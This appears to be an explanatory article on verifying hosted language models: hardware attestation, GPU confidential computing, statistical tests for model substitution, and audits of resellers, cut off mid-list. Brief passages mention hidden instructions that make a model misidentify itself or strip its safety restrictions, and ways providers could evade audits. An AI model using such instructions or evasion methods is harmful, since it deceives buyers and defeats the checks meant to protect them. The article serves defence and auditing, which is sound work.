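# Using trusted hardware to verify the identity, accuracy and service level of hosted language models

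## Hosted models and how hardware attestation works

Most people who use a large language model send text to a company's servers and receive text back, usually paying by the amount of text. They cannot see the machine or the software running on it. Remote attestation gives them some evidence of what is running. A processor on the server signs a statement of what software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker, and a remote party checks the signature. Cloud companies sell the technique under the name confidential computing, mostly to keep data private. Researchers have also proposed using it to let buyers of model access check what they are getting.

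Suppose a buyer pays for a model with 70 billion parameters at full precision. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that the model combines with the buyer's text to produce an answer. At 16 bits each, a common format for published weights, they fill 140 gigabytes. Quantization stores them in fewer bits. At 4 bits they fill about 35 gigabytes, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full model needs at least two H100s and the quantized model fits on one, but the buyer receives text in either case.

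Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that providers have an incentive to covertly swap in a cheaper model, because this lowers their operating costs and customers who see only inputs and outputs have trouble detecting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substitution, considers providers that send only a fraction of requests to an older release, a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family, but bill every request as the advertised model. Customers can't detect this from any single response. An honest provider bears the higher cost of running the advertised model, but can offer buyers only the same assurances as a dishonest rival.

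### The parties and what each of them wants

Several parties can help produce one answer. The model developer trains the weights and either publishes them or keeps them secret. The provider sells access to the model and runs it, often on machines that belong to another company, the cloud operator. A gateway may sit between buyer and provider, forwarding each request to one of several providers. *API-TAIL* used one such gateway, OpenRouter, to reach 26 honest endpoints, each serving one of two open models. The hardware maker (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA) supplies the processors and the keys inside them. A developer that sells access to its own model from its own data centre is also the provider and operator.

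Confidential computing was developed to keep secrets from whoever operates the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to designing such services, describes a setting in which the model's owner wants to hide the weights from everyone else, the user wants to hide the prompts, and the company running the machines wants to assure both that it can see neither. Hiding the weights from the cloud operator does not help a buyer who fears that the provider will substitute another model, because the provider chooses the software.

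The privacy guarantee requires the hardware to be able to prove that the program is the expected one, because a program can keep a secret only if nobody has altered it. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that privacy depends on integrity in this way. Buyers of model access can use the proof of integrity even if they don't need privacy.

### Some basic terms

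Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. Advertised accuracy figures usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with rules for scoring the answers.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same copy of 140 gigabytes of weights by comparing 32-byte hashes.

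A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. Certificates can form a chain, in which a company signs a certificate for a factory's key and the factory's key signs one for a chip. Someone who trusts the company's root certificate can then check each certificate in turn, down to the chip's.

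### The protected machine

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor or virtual machine designed to stop the machine's owner and operating system from reading or altering its memory. On an ordinary cloud server, they can do both. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can access everything inside each virtual machine.

Intel's earlier TEE, SGX, protected a single program, which developers had to write specially and fit into a small amount of memory. Intel TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and the ordinary software it runs. This is called a confidential virtual machine, and Intel calls its version a trust domain. The processor encrypts the trust domain's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have, and the hardware detects attempts to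 corrupt or replay the contents (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The operator can still deny the machine resources or switch it off, because these technologies don't guarantee availability.

Isolation alone would not convince a buyer. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, head of the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, asks a man in the audience to run a program inside a TEE because Bursell does not trust him not to tamper with it. The man says he has done so, but Bursell has no more reason to believe him than to trust him in the first place, so the evidence has to come from the chip.

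### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the provider starts a trust domain on an Intel server to run the 70-billion-parameter model. As the domain starts, the hardware hashes its initial contents, and each stage of the boot process then hashes the next one. These hashes are the measurements. They accumulate in special registers that software cannot simply overwrite. A register accepts only an operation called extending:

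new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A program that loads later cannot remove an earlier program's effect on that value.

The buyer now needs a verifier, software that checks the evidence either on the buyer's own computer or at an outside attestation service. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Without a nonce, a provider could save a good report, change the software and keep presenting the old report.

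The server answers with an attestation report, also called a quote. The report contains the measurements, details of the hardware and firmware that took them, and the nonce, and it is signed with a key backed by Intel's certificates. TDX relies on the older SGX technology for this step, according to a setup guide from Lenovo Press, so a buyer also has to trust the SGX component.

The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key up to Intel's root certificate and checks that root against its own copy. It checks that the firmware versions in the report have no known security holes. Then it compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects.

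A buyer who doesn't check where those reference values come from can lose the whole benefit of attestation. In the best case, the provider publishes its source code, and anyone can compile it into an identical file and hash that file to get the reference value. Gloria Z notes that such builds are not yet the norm. A common alternative is for an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, to sign a statement that a given file came from given source code. If the provider announces a hash that nobody else can reproduce, a match proves only that the machine is running the file the provider hashed.

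At this point the verifier knows that some genuine Intel machine is running the expected software, but not that this machine will answer the buyer's questions. The provider could forward the challenge to a trust domain running that software and serve the prompts from a cheaper machine. Gloria Z raises the same problem for arms-control-style inspections of data centres, where the operator of an attested virtual machine can start a second one beside it running a different model.

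An attested channel closes this gap. The program inside the trust domain generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report, which has room for a short piece of data chosen by the program. The hardware's signature then covers the key as well as the measurements. The buyer's software sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can complete, much as a browser does with a bank's website. If the measured program never releases the private key, the answers on that connection come from that program. Someone has to read the program's code to confirm that it never releases the key.

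The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for this chain of reasoning to hold. For a trust domain, it includes the processor and its firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine, and the program that serves the model. It also includes Intel's handling of its signing keys, because anyone able to certify a false key could produce valid-looking reports without owning a chip. By design, it excludes the hypervisor and the host's operating system.

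### How a GPU joins the protected area

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory and firmware. A GPU connects to the main processor over a standard link called PCIe, and the operator controls the hardware this link passes through. NVIDIA first addressed this risk with a confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

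NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the drivers and an H100. The GPU has its own attestation, parallel to the processor's. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU. At startup, the GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that will sign reports. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine then collects a chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy of NVIDIA's, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

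The GPU's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads a signed file of reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware version and compares the records with those values. The GPU fails verification if any record doesn't match; otherwise, the user can switch it to its ready state.

During startup, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU set up the encrypted link in a separate exchange, where they agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues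 scanned the registers from the host's side in confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations read as zero, but another 1,042 still returned values. The researchers asked NVIDIA to disclose what those registers do. Encryption reduces throughput by about 1 to 3% in a well-configured system, according to Asad and Grunseid's measurements on newer GPUs.

The buyer's verifier can rely on other software to check the GPU. Gloria Z describes a design by Tinfoil, a company that sells private model access, in which a small boot program runs first inside the virtual machine. The program fetches the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the report that the processor signs. The processor's measurements cover the boot program, so a buyer who accepts the program's code can accept its result for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes another option, an NVIDIA online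 service that checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together.

### Several GPUs at once

At full precision, the buyer's model needs at least two H100s, and using more than one GPU weakens the protection on Hopper. The ordinary confidential mode covers one GPU. Another mode, Protected PCIe, places eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. However, NVIDIA left out encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, to gain speed. Someone able to tap those connections might read or change the intermediate results sent over them.

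The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A single Blackwell B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model. For the newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected domain covering a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA says this rack is in full production.

| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic between GPUs |
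|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain |

Sources differ on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 leaves its memory unprotected but Blackwell encrypts it, while NVIDIA's overview of Blackwell mentions encryption only for NVLink. An NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, described a separate challenge for rack-scale systems, which is to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

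Providers also have to set aside whole machines. For confidential containers, a form of packaging common in cloud software, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and to belong to one virtual machine, so a provider with an eight-GPU machine cannot protect two GPUs for one customer and rent out the other six as usual.

When a provider's web page calls a service "confidential", it may also mean protection against someone other than the provider. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on dedicated machines in other companies' data centres, according to the Chinese news report 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The tenant doesn't have to trust the data centre's owner, but NVIDIA's documentation lists the tenant's own host software and administrators as trusted. If the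 tenant is the company selling model access, those are the administrators the buyer wanted to avoid trusting. A confidential virtual machine suits this buyer better, if its measured image gives the provider's staff no way to log in and make changes.

### What a valid report leaves open

A provider could write a serving program that loads the 4-bit weights and labels every answer "full precision", run it in a trust domain and publish the correct reference values. Every step of attestation would succeed, because the machine would be running the program whose reference values the provider published. The nonce would be fresh, the signatures would be valid, the measurements would match and the encrypted channel would end in the right place. The buyer would discover the false label only by reading the program or relying on someone who had read it.

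*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the policy research organisation RAND, defines attestation more loosely, as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance or fairness. A hardware report's signature alone does not provide that assurance. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

The measurements also describe the machine at launch, but a program can change its behaviour afterwards. A compromised operating system could replace files once the machine is running. Unmeasured settings can also change what a program does without changing its hash. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such unmeasured settings when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

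A buyer can learn more from attestation if the loaded program also produces evidence. The program can hash the weights before it uses them and sign the hash with the key it generated inside the protected area. It can also run a benchmark or count the tokens in a request, and sign the result. The attestation report links the signing key to the measured code, so the signed record shows what that code computed. The record is reliable to the extent that the trusted computing base is secure and the code computes what its author claims. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has to inspect the code to verify that claim.

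## What the buyer is promised, and what outside tests can show

A buyer can't tell from a model name and a price list whether an 8-bit copy still counts as the named model, or how far its answers may differ from the original's before the buyer has grounds for complaint. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of hosted models and found that existing lists of security goals had no entry for ensuring that customers receive and pay for what they contracted for. The paper called this goal service integrity and defined it precisely.

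### Service integrity

The definition has two conditions, which must hold for every request x in an agreed workload X:

D(S(x), M∗(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

M∗ is the model in the contract, and S is whatever actually answers the requests. A language model draws each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same request can produce different answers. S(x) and M∗(x) are therefore probability distributions over complete answers to request x. These answers include the hidden reasoning tokens that some models write first and that customers pay for. Both distributions assume the published decoding parameters, which control the random draw. The best known is temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance.

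D is the measure of distance between two distributions that the parties choose in the contract, and ε is the largest distance they accept. One option is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the parties choose this measure and set ε = 0.02, and the contracted model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the served model must answer it correctly between 78% and 82% of the time.

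The other condition concerns the bill. τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed on the request, π is the published price function, and c(S, x) is the amount the provider charged. A provider that misreports the token count breaks this condition. A provider breaks the distance condition if it swaps the model, quantizes it so heavily that the distance exceeds ε, or pads the hidden reasoning with superfluous tokens, even if it counts them correctly.

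Without a tolerance, honest providers would fail the test. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In 16-bit half precision, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its software and on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer.

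Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines and compared the results with those from several commercial services, using 100 prompts and always taking the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared serving programs using the same weights, hardware, prompts and decoding settings, and still found substantial differences.

A tolerance also lets a dishonest provider substitute another model for some requests. If the provider sends a random 2% of requests to another model, the total variation distance from the contracted model is at most 0.02, however bad the other model is. A contract with ε = 0.02 would permit this. A buyer who wants one particular model to answer every request has to specify that separately.

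### Four clauses and the facts behind them

It helps to split the seller's promise into four clauses:

- Identity: particular weights, at a stated precision, answer every request.
- Accuracy: the model achieves the advertised score on a named benchmark.
- Service level: answers arrive within a stated time, and the service is available for a stated share of the month.
- Charge: the bill equals the published price of the tokens used.

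Zhou and colleagues' distance condition is close to the identity clause. It also covers part of the accuracy clause, because a service that is close to M∗ will score about as well as M∗. However, M∗ itself may never have reached the advertised score. Neither condition covers speed or uptime, which Zhou and colleagues treat under a separate goal.

Each clause rests on facts about what the machine loaded, what it computed and what happened outside it.

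| Clause | Loaded | Computed | Outside the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Weights and serving program | This answer, from those weights | Whether the request reached this machine |
| Accuracy | Model, test questions and scoring program | The score | Whether the questions had leaked into the training data |
| Service level | Serving program and its settings | Time spent generating | Network delays and requests that never arrived |
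| Charge | Token-counting program | Token count | Published price and invoice |

An attested program can give evidence of what the machine loaded and computed, but the processor cannot observe the invoice or the network beyond the machine. A buyer can try to check the clauses from outside before asking a provider for any of this evidence.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

If the weights are public, the buyer can run the advertised model on a trusted machine and compare a set of its answers with a set from the service.

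*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats comparing a service with a reference copy as a two-sample hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that both draw their answers from the same distribution. The buyer first sets the chance of flagging an honest service (the false-alarm rate), often at 5%. The test's power is the chance of flagging a service that differs from the reference copy.

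The test needs a number for how different two sets of texts are. Gao and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then combined the average counts into a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average within the service's answers + average within the reference answers − 2 × average between the two sets

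If both sets come from the same distribution, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the buyer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the buyer rejects the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

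In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each of which served one of four Llama models from Meta. To allow for legitimate differences in precision, the researchers failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

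Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The outputs of its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. A substituted model could explain this, but so could a lower temperature, since Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference answers. The MMD measures how far apart two distributions are and can't identify the cause. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test, although Together had disclosed that it used quantization.

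### Quantized copies

Outside tests have the most trouble detecting when a provider has substituted a quantized copy of a model. In 2025, Cai and colleagues tried several methods on 8-bit copies of well-known open models. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, then tested whether the classifiers could identify which version had written new answers. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the answers came from different models.

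Asking the model about itself works no better. The models usually named their model family correctly, but they got details such as their size right less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make them identify themselves as a different model.

Benchmark scores barely changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. The clearest exception was the much smaller Llama 3 8B, whose score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 20.43% to 15.24%. A provider that secretly served the 8-bit copy of the large model would break the identity clause but still meet the accuracy clause on most of these tests. Some buyers might accept that if they paid the 8-bit price.

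Some services also report log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it generated. These numbers are far more sensitive to the model's weights than the text is, but Cai and colleagues found that they also shifted when the same model ran on a different GPU or under different serving software. Providers can decline to report them, as Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius did in March 2025. In an early version of their paper, Cai and colleagues called log-probabilities the strongest software method available. In the NeurIPS version, they concluded that the random variation of production systems defeats this method, and they recommended TEEs.

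*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) describes a test that gets more information from each paid request. It sends each prompt to the service once and generates 100 answers to it on the local reference copy. Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the reference model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The test then finds the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores. If the service runs the same model, that position is equally likely to be anywhere from bottom to top, so the positions for 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, checks whether they are.

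Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test at the same budget of 100 paid requests. They varied the share of requests sent to a quantized copy from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not tell the models apart would score about 0.05, because it would still raise false alarms 5% of the time.

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD test | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD test |
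|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test is better at finding 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test reliably finds 8-bit copies. Both are much better at detecting a hidden instruction that removes a model's safety restrictions, for which the rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895.

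### Substituting only some requests

If a provider sends only a random share ρ of requests to a substitute model, the MMD shrinks to ρ² times its value under full substitution, so at 20% it is only 4% as large. Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of those models. When the 8-bit answers made up a fifth of the mixture, the MMD test flagged it about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag a service that made no substitutions.

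*API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and computes each answer's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under that model. The score is

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest provider's choice of temperature or other settings tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the one temperature at which the scores centre on zero, rescores the answers at that temperature and counts those with z above 3. A substitute model's answers tend to stay above 3 at any temperature. The auditor sets the threshold for the count by running the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use.

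On the 26 honest endpoints, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. When the researchers adjusted the rank test and the MMD test to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, neither detected 10% substitution on short answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

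All three exceptions involved the previous release of the advertised model. In one, the old release ran on its developer's own platform and gave longer answers at default settings. In that case, the method had no power at 10% substitution and a power of only 0.07 at 25%. Endpoints serving 4-bit weights also passed when tested on short answers.

Audits can also flag honest providers. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and *API-TAIL* flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Many services also apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When *API-TAIL* left these penalties out of its list of honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because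 the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

The list of permitted configurations serves much the same purpose as ε in the definition. Each configuration the auditor adds protects some honest providers but may raise the threshold, which makes substitution harder to detect. A contract that fixed the temperature, the penalties and any added instructions would shorten the list, so the buyer could detect substitution more reliably with the same 200 requests.

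A provider may also recognise the audit. Benchmark questions are public, so it can send any prompt that matches one to the genuine model and all others to the cheap one. Fixed questions such as "Who are you?" have the same weakness. The rank test and *API-TAIL* are harder to spot because they use ordinary prompts and send each one once. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

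### Closed models and resold access

These comparisons require a local copy of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has one for their main models. A buyer who is worried about a reseller can use the developer's official service as the reference instead.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify a model by asking it for numerical facts at the edge of what it knows. Models tend to agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. *KBF* uses questions between these extremes, which a given model answers the same way almost every time, sometimes with the same mistake, while other models often answer differently. Official services repeated their recorded answers to such questions 84 to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44 to 79% of the time.

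The auditor first measures how often the official service disagrees with its own earlier answers and takes a cautious upper bound on that rate. Suppose the bound is 10% and the audit has 100 questions. An honest reseller would then give 16 or more mismatched answers less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can flag the endpoint at 16 mismatches.

Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues considered economically plausible, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Each substitution replaced one commercial model with another, which is easier to detect than a quantized copy. In simulations of partial substitution, an extended version detected 95% of cases when 15% of requests went to the substitute. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms failed, most of them selling premium closed models. Once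 the questions exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents another text-only method for gateways. It estimates how many queries an audit needs and, if the substitute is a model already known to the auditor, what fraction of the traffic that model receives.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of resellers. It covers shadow APIs, which are services that resell closed models using their own credentials, without documenting where requests go, and often in countries where the developer does not sell. The audit found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

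Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen queries and matches the answers to known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. In a trial where the researchers controlled which model answered, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures.

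The tool is less convincing when it identifies the substitute. It matched "GPT-5" on two of the services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A 9-billion-parameter model would normally fall much further behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up on standard tests, but the fingerprint match may also be wrong.

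Across 24 endpoints, the price a reseller charged had no measurable relationship with how much accuracy its customers lost, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited the model identity, conversation handling, billing and delays of ten commercial gateways. In one test, they gave the model an identity and a user preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed the preference partway through, and asked about both at the end. A gateway that quietly drops earlier turns to save tokens tends to fail this test. The audit found silent model substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from announced prices.

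Audits of this kind can't settle a complaint against the developer itself, because if the developer quietly weakens a closed model on its official service, the reference changes too. As Zhou and colleagues point out, outsiders can compare the service only with its own past answers. A difference shows that something changed, but not whether the change breaks the contract.

### Faults behind the right name

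Outside testers need nobody's permission, and they examine the answers customers receive, so they can find faults that a check of the weights would miss. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint on all three shadow APIs. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. The researchers guess that the resellers ran the genuine model but cut the reasoning it does before answering, in which case a hash of the weights would have matched.

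Such faults can occur without any intent to cheat. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began checking other companies that serve the models after users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to wrong decoding parameters, but also reports widespread differences between third-party services and Moonshot's own.

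Moonshot AI's first tool, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, tested tool calls, the structured requests by which a model asks other software to do something. In results from November 15, 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the provider Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. A buyer could have trouble reproducing even the correct formatting. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run an earlier Kimi model on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls without a format error, but the engineer's installation was "broken" as first installed.

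Moonshot released a newer set of checks with Kimi K2.6. It first tests whether the service enforces the right decoding parameters, then runs five benchmarks covering images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test is included because long answers reveal quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot publishes its own scores as a reference, including 98.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and plans a public leaderboard of vendors. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is a lot for one customer but not for a developer checking a dozen vendors. Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, and a vendor could cheat by recognising the public questions.

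### Checking the bill from outside

For part of the charge clause, arithmetic is enough. Lin and colleagues compared each gateway's charge with

expected charge = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Cached tokens are parts of the input that the service has already processed for an earlier request, and many providers bill them at a discount. A buyer can count the tokens in the text it sends and receives, and can check the total charge against the reported counts and published prices, but it has to rely on the service for the number of cached tokens.

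Comparing distributions of answers cannot verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens on a bill, because a provider can serve exactly the right model and still overstate the count. These tokens often outnumber those in the visible answer by more than ten to one, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite, so most of a bill can be for text the customer never sees. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues evaluated, the MMD test was the only one for service integrity that a customer could run alone, and it cannot check a bill. The cryptographic and hardware methods all need the provider to take part. A customer cannot switch on a TEE in someone else's data centre, or verify its attestation unless the provider shares the report.

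## Proving which model answered

Suppose the provider runs its service in a confidential virtual machine and shares the attestation report. The buyer of the 70-billion-parameter model wants evidence that particular weights, at full precision, produced a particular answer. A measurement of the serving program doesn't provide this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a program that contains nothing specific to any one model, so that a provider can use it for many models with few changes. Such a program has the same hash whether it loads the full-precision weights or the 4-bit copy, so the weights need their own hash, as do several smaller components.

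### What has to match

For this purpose, a model is everything, apart from the buyer's request, that determines how likely each answer is, ignoring small rounding differences between machines. The weights are by far the largest part, but a provider could change any of the other parts without changing the hash of the weights file.

| Component | What the provider could change |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | How the service splits text into tokens before the model reads it |
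| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones |
| Number format | How many bits each weight takes up in the GPU's memory |
| System prompt | Instructions that the service places before the buyer's text |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, repetition penalties and limits on hidden reasoning |
| Serving code | Everything above, including which weights file it loads |

An adapter can measurably change a model's performance. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, trained adapters, amounting to about 2.1% of the parameters, that make a model less likely to repeat private details from its input. Together with a filter on the model's output, an adapter lowered Ministral 8B's combined score on two multiple-choice tests from 62.5% to 57.2%. The original weights stayed frozen, so a hash of them alone would not reveal the adapter.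 Duddu and He therefore hash the adapter too.

A matching file hash doesn't prove that the model ran in the file's number format. A program can hash the 16-bit file correctly, then round the weights to 4 bits as it loads them onto the GPU, which saves the provider memory. To reveal the rounding, the program has to hash the rounded weights or record the rounding method beside the file's hash.

Cai and colleagues point out that if a provider keeps its sampling temperature secret, a buyer can't tell whether a poor benchmark result comes from a high temperature or a substituted model. A signed record of the temperature would prevent the provider from falsely blaming a high temperature in a dispute. Buyers often choose the temperature themselves, in which case it belongs in the record of the request.

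A full record of the model would therefore look something like this:

hash(weights), hash(tokenizer), hash(adapter), number format, hash(system prompt), default decoding settings

The hardware already measures the serving code. Separate entries for components such as the system prompt and the weights are more useful than one combined hash, because the buyer can then tell which one changed. Existing designs leave out some of these entries. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attesting facts about large models, records hashes of the request, the model, the tokenizer and the answer, along with the GPU's attestation. Duddu and He include the system prompt in their record. Neither record has an entry for the temperature, so a verifier would have to find it in the measured code.

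### From the weights file to one answer

The evidence of which model answered starts before the serving program opens the weights file. In a service that Cai and colleagues built, the processor measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small starting file system and the kernel's start-up command. These measurements do not cover the main disk, which holds the serving program, so the researchers put a disk-checking program in the starting file system and the disk's expected hash in the start-up command. If someone alters the disk, the check fails, and altering the check or the expected hash changes the measurements.

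The serving program then copies the weights into protected memory and hashes that copy. It must not hash the file on disk and then read it again, because the host controls the disk and could swap the file between the two reads.

Duddu and He's design, the Trusted Model Environment, extends this evidence to individual answers. The program hashes the weights once, at start-up, and reuses the result. It also generates a signing key in protected memory. The hardware attests this key once, and the program can then sign records without requesting a new hardware report each time. Duddu and He built the design for people who want to run a model over one another's private data, but a buyer of model access could use the same signatures.

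Each answer involves three signed records:

model record = Sign(hash(weights), nonce)

input record = Sign(hash(input), nonce)

answer record = Sign(hash(system prompt, input record, model record, answer), nonce)

The answer record contains the other two, so nobody can take a signed answer and attach it to another model or another request.

A buyer of the 70-billion-parameter model would make four checks:

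1. The hardware's report covers both the signing key and the expected serving program.
2. The weights hash equals the hash of the published weights, which the buyer can compute from a downloaded copy.
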